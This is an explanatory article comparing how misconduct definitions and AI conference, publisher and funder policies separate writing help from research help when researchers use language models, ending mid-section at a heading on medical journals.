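# Language models in AI research: how integrity rules separate help with writing from help with the research

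## Research integrity and the uses of language models in AI research

Research integrity is the set of standards that lets researchers rely on each other's published work. Readers need to know that the experiments took place as described and that the people named as authors take responsibility for them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make both harder to be sure of because researchers now use them in almost every part of a study. A model can correct the grammar of a finished paper, but it can also propose the hypothesis, write the code for the experiment and interpret the results. Conferences, journals and funders have responded with rules, many of which treat help with writing differently from help with the research itself.

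Writing use means using a language model on the text of a paper, from correcting grammar to drafting whole sections. Its mildest form is copy-editing, which changes spelling, grammar and phrasing but not the claims or reasoning. Research use means using a model for the substance of a study: hypotheses, design, data, code, proofs, analysis or interpretation.

### From an idea to a reviewed paper

A typical experimental paper in AI starts with an idea, for instance that a certain training method makes a model less likely to invent facts. The researcher searches earlier work to see whether somebody has already tried it, then designs a test by choosing a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), picking rival methods to compare against, and deciding how often to repeat each run. The researcher then writes the code, prepares whatever data the method needs, and analyzes the results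 to see whether the gain is larger than the ordinary variation between runs and which part of the method produced it. Finally, the authors write the paper and submit it to a conference, where other researchers review it. In a theoretical paper, a theorem and its proof take the place of the experiment.

At the start of a research project, a language model can list gaps in the literature or suggest hypotheses. During design, it can propose comparisons the researcher had not considered. It can write the training code, generate artificial examples or label real ones. In the analysis, it can run the statistics, draw the plots and offer explanations. It can also draft or polish the paper, and a reviewer can ask a model to summarise the paper or write the review.

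Mistakes are easier to spot at some of these stages than at others. If a model garbles a sentence while correcting it, readers can see the error in the paper. But suppose a model writes the script that averages the scores, and the script silently skips every run that crashed. The average goes up, the plot looks fine, and the text describes the plot accurately, so a reviewer who reads only the paper cannot detect the mistake.

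### Four roles for a model

A further complication in AI research is that language models are also the subject of many papers. A paper can mention a model on every page even though its authors had no help from one. A model can have four roles in this research, and they need to be kept separate.

A language model can be the object of study, with its output as the data. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) is about Asta, a set of AI tools for scientists from the Allen Institute for AI, and the publications it cites in its answers. The institute's public dataset for such research covers 113,000 queries and roughly 4 million citations.

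Researchers can also use a language model as part of their method. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to sort 30,000 queries to the research tool Asta by purpose and phrasing. They also used a model to judge the quality of Asta's reports. Users clicked through to a paper from 5.5% of the reports rated high and 3.8% of those rated low. Readers need to know how the judging worked to trust those figures, and the paper's appendices include the prompts and label definitions.

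The same activity can fall under either role. Wang, Makarova, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, also had models assess texts, but they were testing the assessments themselves. The texts were literature reviews that graduate students had written in English as a second language.

A model acts as an assistant when it helps the researcher think or work, and as a drafter when it produces text for the paper. One Asta user sought an assistant's help, describing bacterial strains that provoked a stronger immune response than the unmodified strain, asking why, and adding "Discuss my results". Another user wanted a drafter to produce a full Materials and Methods section, suitable for submission to a journal in plant or environmental science. A methods section records what the researchers did, so a model that writes one without a record of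 their work supplies claims about the procedure as well as the prose.

Researchers routinely reported the models they studied or used as instruments long before anyone wrote an AI policy. A paper that tests a model has to name it for the finding to mean anything, and a paper that measures with a model has to describe the measurement. SciBERT, a language model for scientific text that researchers have used as a classifier, dates from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The UK Research Integrity Office notes in *Embracing AI with integrity* (2025) that many disciplines have long built AI methods into their research, including machine learning for large-scale data analysis. Models used as assistants or drafters are different because the finished paper need not show any trace of them. A results table, for example, doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the script behind it. Colleagues and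 paid editors used to provide this kind of help, and authors either thanked them in the acknowledgements or did not mention them.

### Misconduct and honest error

The current US definition of research misconduct stands in HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), a rule of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Institutions must follow it for allegations they receive from 1 January 2026. It names three acts, whether they happen in proposing, performing or reviewing research or in reporting its results:

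- Fabrication means inventing data or results and then entering them in the record or reporting them.
- Falsification means tampering with the materials, equipment or processes of a study, or altering or leaving out some of its data or results, so that the record misrepresents the research.
- Plagiarism means taking another person's "ideas, processes, results, or words" without proper credit.

For a finding of research misconduct, an act of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism must depart significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community, and the person must have committed it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The evidence must also make misconduct more likely than not. HHS defines acting intentionally as acting with the aim of carrying out the act, knowingly as acting with awareness of it, and recklessly as acting with "indifference to a known risk" of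 fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Honest error and differences of opinion are not misconduct.

In the earlier example, a script skipped the crashed runs. Omitting them misrepresents the results, so it fits the definition of falsification. A researcher who noticed the omission and published anyway acted knowingly. One who knew that generated scripts often drop data and did not care to check may have been reckless. One who tested the script with reasonable care and missed the fault made an honest error and owes readers a correction. The paper is equally wrong in all three cases. Recklessness depends on whether the risk was known, and AI researchers would struggle to claim they had never heard of models making things up. How far authors should answer for output they did not check is a separate dispute.

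Misconduct and honest error are both hard to prove afterwards. The institution has to prove misconduct, but a researcher who pleads honest error has to prove the error. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), the HHS office that oversees these cases, issued guidance on generative AI in August 2026. According to the University of Arizona's summary in *Generative AI in Research*, researchers carry the same burden when an AI tool has altered their data, even in ways they might not notice. ORI also wants evidence beyond the result of an AI detector, software that estimates whether a model generated a passage. The university tells its researchers to keep all their chat logs. In *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, Spector-Bagdady expects unintentional fabrication, falsification and plagiarism to become more common, and thinks it will be difficult to establish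 either the errors or the intent afterwards. She would rather have research communities set accepted standards in advance for using the tools.

All three categories predate chatbots and appear in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020). Their application to AI is new, and the official readings do not quite agree. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, published examples with ORI staff in May 2026. One is generating data with AI and claiming to have obtained it another way, which could be fabrication or falsification. Another is presenting non-existent references as real, which "could constitute data fabrication" (NIH, 2026). ORI's August guidance, as Arizona summarizes it, is narrower because an invented reference may not count as fabricated data unless the references are themselves the data, as in a literature review.

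Plagiarism is the hardest form of research misconduct to apply to language models. The definition refers to another person's words, and HHS defines a person as an individual, a company or some other legal entity, which a language model is not. Read literally, the definition does not cover passing off a paragraph that a model composed afresh, unless the paragraph reproduces somebody's text or idea. NIH says only that copying substantial portions of text with AI tools without disclosure "could be plagiarism". AACOM's *Policy on Faculty and Preceptor Use of Generative AI in Research*, a template for osteopathic medical colleges, goes much further and classes pasted AI text without attribution as plagiarism and research misconduct. The literal reading seems better, so a conference that objects to undisclosed drafting cannot rely on the misconduct definition to forbid it and needs its own rule.

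Using a model for research is closer to the core of the definition of research misconduct than using it for writing, since fabrication and falsification concern data and results. The definition also covers ideas, and a model may offer a hypothesis that somebody else has already published. *Policing plagiarism of ideas in generative AI-assisted research writing* (2026), a commentary from Northwestern University, makes the user responsible for checking.

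The HHS rule covers only biomedical and behavioural research supported by the Public Health Service, so most AI conference papers fall outside it. The wider Federal Policy on Research Misconduct, which ORI reproduces in its introductory course, uses the same three definitions. The National Science Foundation, which funds computer science, has added that a person can commit misconduct through AI-based tools as well as directly; Ohio State's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines* quote the wording.

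### What authorship certifies

Researchers who put their names on a paper claim to have contributed to it and promise to answer for the result. Many journals have authors state this in a note. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary by five researchers at Weill Cornell Medicine and Columbia University, includes such a note. All five read and approved the final version, and three also agreed to ensure that any questions about the work are properly resolved.

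A language model can do much of the work listed in a paper's author contribution notes, including drafting and data analysis, but it cannot promise to take responsibility for the paper. The University of Utah's *Guidance on the use of AI in research* describes a consensus among journals and research communities that AI models do not meet the requirements of authorship. Disputes over authorship and credit are not misconduct under the HHS rule, so enforcing these standards falls mostly to journals, conferences and universities.

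### Where assistance with writing ends

Feng and colleagues also draw one of the clearer distinctions between help with writing and participation in research. In what they call LLM-assisted writing, the model transforms, summarises and restructures language. It does not generate the scientific intent, formulate the questions, design the study or take responsibility for the validity of the results. They contrast this with agentic research, in which a system takes part in the scientific decisions.

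They compare the writing model to editorial services and, more surprisingly, to statistical software, which does analysis and has nothing to do with prose. So they are distinguishing between carrying out a decision and making one, not between a paper's wording and its substance. A researcher who tells a model exactly which test to run is using it for research, but on this view the model is still a tool.

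The authors concede that the distinction blurs in practice when researchers rely heavily on models for ideas, literature synthesis or analytical support. Their own data illustrate the problem. They trained a SciBERT classifier on human-written abstracts and on abstracts a model had rewritten, then applied it to a set of 69,209 health informatics articles to identify the LLM-assisted papers among those published after ChatGPT's release. Compared with the other recent papers, the flagged ones covered fewer topics and cited more references from a wider range of subjects. More of their first authors worked outside English-speaking countries, and their early citation impact was no lower.

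Those results count against the assumption that papers written with a model's help are poor, although, as the authors say, citations do not measure scientific quality. The results cannot support the distinction between help with writing and help with research, because the classifier responds to wording, and a flagged abstract is no evidence of where the hypothesis came from. The longer reference lists may even indicate that some of these researchers used models to explore the literature as well as to polish sentences.

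### What researchers ask models to do

Haddad and colleagues provide a more direct view by using logs of what people typed. Their Asta Interaction Dataset holds 258,935 queries from February to August 2025, all from users who had opted in. Users sent the queries to two tools. ScholarQA answers a question with a cited report, and PaperFinder returns a ranked list of papers. The table gives the share of labelled queries for selected purposes. A query can have several labels, so the columns do not sum to 100%.

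| Purpose of the query | ScholarQA | PaperFinder |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring a broad topic | 51.6% | 65.0% |
| Defining or explaining a concept | 28.2% | 23.5% |
| Guidance on methods and procedures | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Drafting academic documents | 6.2% | no figure |
| Finding citations or evidence | 5.7% | 7.7% |
| Analysing research gaps and limitations | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| Problem solving and ideation | 1.7% | 1.1% |
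| Interpreting data | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Generating or expanding content | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Most users were searching for or trying to understand existing work. Of the less common requests, more were for guidance on methods than for drafting, and computer science queries were the most likely to be requests for ideas. Some users pasted paragraphs from their own drafts and asked a question about them, so even a single query can be hard to classify as writing use or research use.

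The percentages are not a reliable measure of how researchers use AI in general. Both tools are built to find and summarise literature, so someone who wants code or a polished introduction would probably use a general chatbot or a coding agent instead. The analysis covers only the first query of each PaperFinder conversation, so it misses later requests. GPT-4.1 assigned the labels, so they include its mistakes. The logs end in August 2025, which is a long time ago for this kind of tool. Still, the logs show that people were already asking for help with methods, interpretation and drafting, even in a product for literature search.

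## How AI conferences separate writing help from research help

AI researchers publish mainly at annual conferences. Each conference's program chairs, who run its review process, set the rules for that year, so a rule on language models can change completely from one year to the next. *Generative AI Policies under the Microscope* (2024), a study of leading computer science conferences, found that many had no policy on generative AI. The rest varied in how lenient they were, what they asked authors to disclose and how they punished breaches.

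The main machine learning conferences now all have policies on the use of language models. They all hold the human authors responsible for everything in a paper, whichever tool produced it. They disagree about which kinds of help to forbid and which to make authors declare, and have tried four tests for deciding: whether a model generated the text, how new the model's contribution was, whether the model was part of the method, and which task it did.

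### ICML's ban on generated text

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Within two months, the program chairs of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned papers that included text from a large language model, unless the authors presented that text as part of their experimental analysis. The exception protected papers about language models, which have to include model output as data.

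After authors asked what the ban covered, ICML's *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM* narrowed it. The chairs explained that they had meant only text a model had produced entirely. Authors could still use a model to edit or polish their own text, as they might use Grammarly, an online dictionary or a machine translation system.

The chairs' reasons were mostly unsettled questions, such as whether a model's output is novel or merely derived from existing work, and whether it belongs to the user, the developer who trained the model, or the people who created the training examples. The answers would affect reviewing and, through it, people's careers, but the chairs had not had time to study the questions. They were particularly worried about plagiarism, so they chose to be cautious for one year and promised to revisit the decision.

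This rule is easy to apply to a corrected comma or to an essay that a model wrote from a one-line request. It is harder to apply when an author types eight rough bullet points and a model turns them into a fluent paragraph. The author supplied every claim but hardly any of the wording. That goes beyond the "light editing" of an author's own text that the chairs allowed, yet the paragraph is not quite entirely the model's work either. Translation is also awkward, because if an author writes a paper in Korean and has a model translate it, all the English wording is the model's. The chairs' remark about translation systems suggests they would have accepted it.

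ICML's ban depended almost entirely on authors choosing to obey it. The chairs conceded that generated text is difficult to detect, and ICML ran no automated check. They planned to investigate a submission only if someone raised a serious concern about it, and then to treat the concern like an accusation of plagiarism.

Some researchers objected to the ban itself. VentureBeat quoted a doctoral researcher in computer graphics at the University of Toronto, a non-native English speaker who used a language model. The researcher compared language models to Photoshop and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, which also have honest and dishonest uses. The clarification partly met this objection by allowing researchers to use models for polishing and apparently for translation, but not for generating the draft itself.

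The ban did not cover the use of models in research. A model could have proposed the hypothesis, written all the code and interpreted the results, and the paper would have complied as long as people wrote the text. But the chairs' reasons for the ban apply to research use too. If nobody knows whether a model's paragraph is derivative, the same is true of its hypothesis, and a borrowed hypothesis undermines a paper's claim to originality more than a borrowed sentence does.

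By 2026 ICML had dropped the ban. It now lets authors use language models for help with "writing or research" and holds them fully responsible for the result, including generated content that might count as plagiarism or misconduct. The call for papers encourages authors to explain any notable uses in their research methodology, but it doesn't require them to disclose any use, and the encouragement doesn't cover help with writing. Authors have to decide for themselves what is notable, but the vagueness does little harm because ICML doesn't penalize them for guessing wrong.

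### ACL's scale of novelty

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the society for research on human language and computers, was writing its own rule in the same months as ICML's ban. The program chairs of its 2023 conference sorted help into six cases by how much of the content came from the model, rather than forbidding generated text. ACL Rolling Review, the shared review system for ACL's conferences, still uses the six cases with some changes.

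| What the model supplies | ACL 2023 | ACL Rolling Review now |
|---|---|---|
| Polished or paraphrased versions of the author's own text | Allowed, with no disclosure | Allowed; only proofreading tools escape disclosure |
| Short suggestions during typing | Allowed, with no disclosure | Allowed, with no disclosure |
| Relevant literature | Allowed, if the authors read and discuss what they cite | Allowed, under the usual standards for citations |
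| Text about ideas that already exist | Authors say where it is and convince reviewers that they checked it | The same |
| New research ideas, which the authors then develop | Chairs suggest acknowledging the model and looking for earlier sources | Authors should disclose the use and search for earlier work |
| New ideas together with new text | Discouraged, though authors may argue their case to reviewers | A model cannot meet the requirements of co-authorship |

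ACL's scale also distinguishes between kinds of writing help. Polishing a sentence and explaining a familiar technique both count as help with writing, but an explanation contains claims that may be wrong or copied, so ACL expects authors to identify and check it. In 2023 the chairs suggested using block quotes where a model had reproduced existing text word for word, and they wanted citations for both the text and its ideas.

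The ACL chairs advised treating a research idea from a model like a suggestion from a human colleague. If the colleague would deserve co-authorship or an acknowledgement for it, the authors should acknowledge the model. They should also look for the idea in earlier work, because it most likely came from other people. The chairs thought a contributor of both the ideas and the text seemed to fit the definition of a co-author, which a model cannot be.

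Their concern was partly for reviewers, who are volunteers and may fairly expect not to have to look for a model's errors or for passages it copied from its training data. They also warned that even copy-editing, the mildest kind of help, can change what a sentence means. An author who isn't fluent enough in English to notice such a change may do better with simple, accurate English.

The test for new ideas is subjective because it depends on what seems new to the authors. A newcomer to a field may disclose a well-known idea that a specialist might find obvious and not disclose. The newcomer is also less likely to find the earlier paper the idea came from, and ACL is most concerned about missed sources of this kind.

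The six cases also leave out data, statistical analysis and the interpretation of results. ACL Rolling Review covers these through a checklist, completed at submission, that asks authors whether they used AI assistants in "research, coding, or writing". Those who did must describe the use in the form or point to the section of the paper that describes it, and they must justify any omission. In 2023 the equivalent question concerned writing assistants, and the chairs did not intend it to lead to automatic rejections. ACL Rolling Review now warns that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to desk rejection, in which the organisers reject a paper for breaking a rule without judging its science.

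Authors must now disclose help with code in the same checklist as help with writing, whereas the 2023 chairs treated code as a separate matter. The chairs asked authors to acknowledge coding assistants, for instance in the code's README file. They also wanted authors to check for plagiarism, because Copilot was then the subject of a lawsuit and might suggest snippets with incompatible licences.

In 2023, authors did not have to disclose tools that helped only with language, which the chairs said included paraphrasing. The current exemption covers tools that only assist with proofreading. Rephrasing a paragraph with a chatbot goes beyond proofreading, so on a strict reading authors must now disclose a use that was exempt in 2023. Many will probably miss this change because paraphrasing and proofreading still appear under the same heading.

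The other change concerns work in which a model produces both new ideas and new text. ACL Rolling Review introduces all six cases as appropriate uses, but for this one it gives only the statement about co-authorship and omits the old discouragement, so it is unclear whether authors may submit such work. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) partly addresses this by requiring every author to have contributed substantially to the design, data or analysis, to have drafted the paper or revised it critically, to have approved the final version, and to accept accountability for it. People who only approved a model's ideas and text would fail the first requirement and probably the second.

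Under the same policy, authors should disclose generated content in the acknowledgements, for example with "Section 3 was written with inputs from ChatGPT". Serious breaches can lead to a public correction or, rarely, a retraction. The European chapter's 2027 conference, EACL, refers its authors to these guidelines, so the 2023 scale still applies.

### NeurIPS and the model as part of the method

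The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) uses a narrower test. Authors must describe a model's role in implementing their method if the model is an "important, original, or non-standard component" of the method. The description belongs in the experimental setup section, which would also cover the data and hardware.

In 2025 NeurIPS exempted spell checkers, grammar suggestions and "programming aid for editing purposes". An accompanying FAQ extended the exemption to any writing, editing or formatting that does not affect the core methodology, rigour or originality of the research. To study how researchers were using the tools, the chairs asked authors to report those uses in a survey instead.

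NeurIPS (2026) kept the test, added AI agents to it and gave the example of a paper about using a language model as a search heuristic, where the model suggests which candidate solutions the program should try next. A different model would make different suggestions, which might change the results, so anyone repeating the study needs to know which model it used. Using a model to correct the paper's grammar doesn't affect the results. The chairs connect the rule to rigour and transparency, and nearly all of it makes sense as a list of what a reader would need to repeat the study.

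For the same reason, the rule leaves out models that propose hypotheses. Such a model isn't a component of the method, and a hypothesis can be tested without knowing who thought of it. A NeurIPS author could therefore take the hypothesis, the reading list and a complete first draft from a model and declare none of it. The test covers models used as instruments but barely covers those used as assistants or drafters. The 2025 answers may restrict this, because they withhold the exemption where help with writing affects the originality of the research, but NeurIPS does not explain how an author would recognise when it does.

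The rule is hardest to apply to code. The 2026 exemption covers "basic code assistance", which is broader than the previous year's exemption for help with editing. Completing a half-typed line is surely basic, and writing the whole training and evaluation program from a paragraph of instructions surely isn't. But that program may be just a conventional way of running the experiment, in which case the agent that wrote it isn't an important or original component of the approach either. The rule therefore doesn't settle how to treat the agent. The same conference's datasets track, NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets, exempts "routine" uses such as basic coding assistance, which does little to clarify the boundary.

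The word "non-standard" will also cover fewer uses as habits change. Grading answers with a language model was once unusual, but an author today might reasonably call it standard. Any one of the three adjectives is enough to require a description, so authors who consider only "non-standard" will fail to report important components that everybody uses.

NeurIPS relies more on penalties for bad content than on requiring authors to declare their use of language models. Its 2026 handbook treats invented citations as a violation of its code of conduct and warns that a model given only high-level instructions may put false data into a plot. In 2025 the chairs reserved the right to revoke a paper's publication status after the conference, for example over unverified references. An author may therefore not disclose that a model drafted the literature review, but the paper can still be revoked because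 of what the model wrote.

NeurIPS took almost the opposite approach in 2026 for position papers, which argue for a view rather than mainly report new results. It allowed AI tools in the research behind these papers but required people to write the papers themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes.

### From any use to a list of tasks at ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) initially applied the same disclosure rule to writing help and research help. For the 2026 conference, it required authors to disclose any use of a language model, both in the paper and in the submission form. The program chairs based this rule on the conference's code of ethics, which requires researchers to acknowledge all contributions to their work. They discussed the two kinds of help under separate headings, and for research they stressed that authors must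 verify and validate the model's contributions. Desk rejection was one possible penalty.

Because ICLR applied the same rule to every category of use, authors could not break it by misjudging the category. But the rule covered "any" use, and ICLR's announcement listed improvements to grammar and wording among the uses to disclose. ACL excludes predictive keyboards and spell checkers, which may run on language models, but ICLR's announcement did not. A careful author would therefore have declared even a corrected preposition, and readers would have had to sort through many such declarations to find the papers in which a model had designed the experiment.

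For the 2027 conference, with papers due on 16 September 2026, the organisers divided the tasks. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* has two lists, one of uses that authors must disclose and one of uses it recommends disclosing. The disclosure goes in a section that ICLR requires in every paper. The two lists are easier to compare when grouped by stage of the study:

| Stage | Required disclosure | Recommended disclosure |
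|---|---|---|
| Ideas and theory | Proposing or refining hypotheses; helping to develop theoretical models or conceptual frameworks | Brainstorming; discovering research topics or identifying gaps |
| Mathematics | Formulating mathematical claims; providing critical ingredients for a proof; helping to write proofs | None |
| Design | Designing methodology or experiments, or giving feedback on them | Suggesting experimental parameters; formulating survey or interview questions |
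| Data | Generating synthetic data sets; cleaning and reformatting a data set | Transcribing recordings of research material |
| Building | Implementing methods | Creating or editing software code; creating artifacts |
| Analysis | Supporting qualitative and thematic analysis; interpreting results | Creating or modifying scientific figures or images |
| Literature | None | Searching for information; identifying relevant literature; summarising or analysing it; formatting references |
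| Text | Helping with translation | Drafting parts of the paper; editing for readability; suggesting a structure; proposing a title or keywords |

Most of the required tasks are research uses, and nearly all the help with text is in the recommended column. Help with writing out proofs is a reasonable exception, because in a theoretical paper the written argument is the result, and a model that fills in a missing step has contributed to the mathematics.

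The lists are less clear about code. "Implement methods" is required and "create or edit software code" is only recommended, but machine learning researchers usually implement methods by writing software. ICLR does not say how to tell the two apart. The code for the paper's own method could count as an implementation, and everything else, such as plotting scripts, as software. Or the distinction could depend on how much the model did, so that building a method from a description counts as implementing it and fixing a function counts as editing code.

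The choice matters for a script like the one that silently skipped crashed runs, because the script is part of the evaluation and not the paper's method. On the first reading, authors would have to disclose that a model correctly implemented the method, but not that a model wrote the faulty measurement script. Reading "implement methods" to include the methods of evaluation would be safer, and an author in doubt can disclose without using any of the page limit, since the disclosure section does not count towards it.

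Ideas raise a similar problem, because help that requires disclosure and help for which it is only recommended can come within minutes of each other in the same conversation. If a model lists ten gaps in the literature and the researcher turns one of them into a hypothesis, disclosure is recommended. If the model states the hypothesis itself, or improves the researcher's version, disclosure is required. Feedback on methodology must also be reported, and asking a chatbot whether a comparison is fair seems to be enough to count. An author may have to declare that question even if they ignored the answer, though they would not have to declare that a model wrote their introduction.

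Translation is the oddest entry because it is the only help with ordinary prose that ICLR makes authors disclose. The policy gives no reason. The entry may refer to research material, such as a benchmark translated by a model, where a mistake would corrupt the data. If it refers to the paper itself, ACL's old warning suggests a justification, because an author who needs a translation may be unable to check that it preserves the claims. But the requirement would then burden people who write first in another language, while ICLR only recommends disclosure when a native speaker has a model draft the same pages. ICML's chairs had counted machine translation among the ordinary aids that their ban still allowed.

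ICLR's lists include qualitative and thematic analysis, but neither mentions the statistical tests that most experimental papers use. Using a model to choose and run such a test probably still falls under the required list, because it involves writing code and perhaps interpreting results or designing the experiment. ICLR describes the listed items as common subtasks and encourages authors to add as much detail as they like.

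### AISTATS, ACM, AAAI and IEEE

The International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics (AISTATS) changed its policy even faster than ICLR. For its 2026 conference, AISTATS (2025) allowed authors to use language models, for example to check grammar, and held them responsible for all the content. For 2027, AISTATS requires an AI Use Statement immediately before the references. Authors who used no AI tools must say so in the statement, and the organisers desk-reject any paper without one.

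AISTATS requires authors to disclose nearly the same uses in the statement as ICLR does, including translation and the implementation of methods, and it likewise only recommends disclosing help with code. It adds that the duty applies to "substantive assistance", so an author who asked a chatbot one question about a comparison and ignored the answer could reasonably leave it out.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society that runs conferences across computer science, separates the two much more sharply. Under its 2023 rule, authors could create content with generative AI but had to disclose it fully, for instance in the acknowledgements. *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, written for authors at SIGCSE TS, ACM's conference on computing education, explains that ACM has since stopped requiring disclosure for help with writing but still requires it for research.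 Authors at SIGCSE TS must describe research uses in detail in the methods section, including generated code, datasets and figures.

*ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), a commentary by a general co-chair of the 2027 ACM conference on recommender systems, welcomes the end of the requirement to disclose AI help with writing and predicts that the requirement to disclose help with research will soon look just as outdated. The writer, who works on automating research on recommender systems and had an AI write most of the post, argues that authors often cannot know where AI was involved. A code editor may complete a function with a model, for example, and a spreadsheet may fill in missing values. When several agents choose the data, write the code and select the comparisons, saying that the authors used AI would be about as informative as saying that they used software. The commentary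 recommends detailed logs and version histories that let readers inspect what happened.

Hidden AI is a good argument against any rule that covers every use, and it also weakens the case for ACM's requirement to report help with code. The argument has less force for hypotheses or experimental designs, because researchers notice when a chatbot suggests one. The commentary *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* also keeps a distinction between help with writing and help with research. It says authors should still report what matters for reproducing and interpreting a result, such as the use of model-generated synthetic data, which is close to the NeurIPS test.

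For its 2027 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) lets authors use generative AI "judiciously" in preparing their manuscripts. Its call for papers has no disclosure requirement and doesn't mention help with the research. AAAI threatens sanctions for plagiarism and non-existent references. It can also punish authors for one use in writing, having a model reword a paper so that they can submit near-duplicates and improve their chances. Penalties for ethics violations range from desk rejection to bans of several years.

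IEEE, an engineering society that also runs many computing conferences, asks authors to disclose their use of AI in the acknowledgements. They must name the AI system, identify the sections it affected and explain how they used it. This format works more easily for a drafted introduction than for a hypothesis, which shapes every section.

### One paper under the different rules

Suppose a team submits a paper on a training method that makes a language model less likely to invent facts. A model proposed the hypothesis that the method works by teaching the trained model to admit ignorance. It also built a synthetic test set of questions with no true answer, wrote the code that scores the replies, found the related work and drafted the introduction. The team checked everything, and the references are real.

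In the table, "declare" means the authors must or should report the use, and "no duty" means the rule allows the use without a report. The judgements come from applying each rule's wording to this paper, and some are less clear-cut than others.

| Rule | Hypothesis | Synthetic test set | Scoring code | Related work | Introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2023 | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty | Banned |
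| ICML 2026 | Encouraged if notable | Encouraged if notable | Encouraged if notable | No duty | No duty |
| ACL 2023 | Acknowledgement suggested | Not covered | Declare | Declare | Declare; discouraged if it adds ideas |
| ACL Rolling Review | Declare | Declare | Declare | Declare | Declare |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | No duty | Declare | Unclear | No duty | No duty |
| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | Declare | Declare | Declare | Declare | Banned |
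| ICLR 2026 | Declare | Declare | Declare | Declare | Declare |
| ICLR 2027 | Declare | Declare | Recommended, perhaps required | Recommended | Recommended |
| AISTATS 2027 | Declare | Declare | Recommended, perhaps required | Recommended | Recommended |
| ACM, current | Probably declare | Declare | Declare | Probably no duty | No duty |
| AAAI 2027 | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |

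The rules disagree about the introduction. ICML's old ban and the NeurIPS rule for position papers would both exclude the paper because of it, while the NeurIPS main track and ACM would not require disclosure. Only ACL's scale considers two uses in combination. An introduction about familiar background counts as text about existing ideas, but this one presents a hypothesis that came from the same model, so it arguably belongs with new ideas and new text, the use that ACL discouraged in 2023.

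Current rules that require any disclosure differ least on the test set. It directly affects the result, and a reader who wants to repeat the experiment or doubts the score needs to know how the questions were produced. ICML's 2023 exception would have allowed the paper to include some of those questions because they are part of the experimental analysis.

The rules treat a hypothesis suggested by a model differently because they serve different purposes. ICLR's 2026 rule and ACL's scale are partly about credit, so a borrowed idea matters even when the experiment that tests it is sound. NeurIPS wants readers to be able to understand and repeat the method, so where the idea came from doesn't matter. Each rule is reasonable for its purpose, but a conference can't use a rule about reproducibility to find out how much of its authors' thinking comes from models.

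The stricter rules look weakest on scoring code, since a fault in that code could produce a paper's main finding. ACM and ACL Rolling Review clearly require authors to report that a model wrote the code. ICLR and AISTATS may only recommend reporting it, and NeurIPS might count the model's help as basic assistance.

These differences affect authors who resubmit a rejected paper to another conference. NeurIPS scheduled its 2026 decisions for 24 September. The AISTATS deadlines were 29 September for abstracts and 6 October for full papers. A team rejected by NeurIPS therefore had less than two weeks to write a compulsory statement that covered the origin of the hypothesis, which NeurIPS had not asked about. Unless the team had kept its chat logs, it had to write that part from memory.

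## How journals, funders and public bodies set the threshold

Unlike conferences, journals take submissions all year, and the guidance of a large publisher or public body can reach researchers in every field. Most of these organisations describe the threshold for reporting language model use in a phrase, and authors must judge whether they have reached it.

Oxford University Press surveyed researchers before revising its guidelines for authors and editors in September 2026, and 74% were unclear about when to disclose AI use (Heaton, 2026, *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*). The wording of such guidelines also keeps changing. The European Commission revised its guidelines in October, and the publisher PLOS explained its own changes on 2 December in an editorial, *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

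### "Substantial" use in the European guidelines

The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), now in their fourth version, are non-binding, so a researcher who ignores them breaks no rule unless a funder or employer has adopted them. Laws and the specific requirements of a funder, university or discipline take precedence over the guidelines. The Commission describes its recommendations as existing principles of research integrity applied to AI, "not new requirements, or separate standards for AI-assisted research". One of those principles is that disclosure is necessary for trust.

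The Commission first issued the guidelines in 2024. In its notice of the October revision, *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research* (2026), it calls this the most comprehensive update so far. The Commission added guidance on agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks with some autonomy) and expanded its advice on peer review and evaluating funding proposals.

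In the third version of its guidance, from May 2026, the European Commission asked researchers to detail the tools they had "used substantially" in their research. A footnote explained that using generative AI as a "basic editorial support tool" was not substantial. Using it to interpret data analysis, review the literature, identify research gaps, formulate aims or develop hypotheses could count as substantial. Researchers also had to consider whether the AI "meaningfully shapes results" and, if it did, note this in the methods section or its equivalent, following their journal's guidelines or the standards of their discipline.

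In April 2025, the European Commission's footnote exempted a "basic author support tool". That phrase might have covered a chatbot that turns notes into paragraphs, since it supports an author. The May version refers to editorial support instead, which is harder to apply to the same chatbot. It also added use of AI "as a method or source" to the examples of use that could be substantial.

Both versions left some uses between editing and research unclassified. Drafting an introduction from an outline, for example, goes beyond basic editorial support but need not involve anything on the list of potentially substantial uses. The Commission wrote only that the listed uses "could have a substantial impact", but they included identifying research gaps, which ICLR recommends disclosing but does not require authors to disclose.

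### Any use, in medical journals

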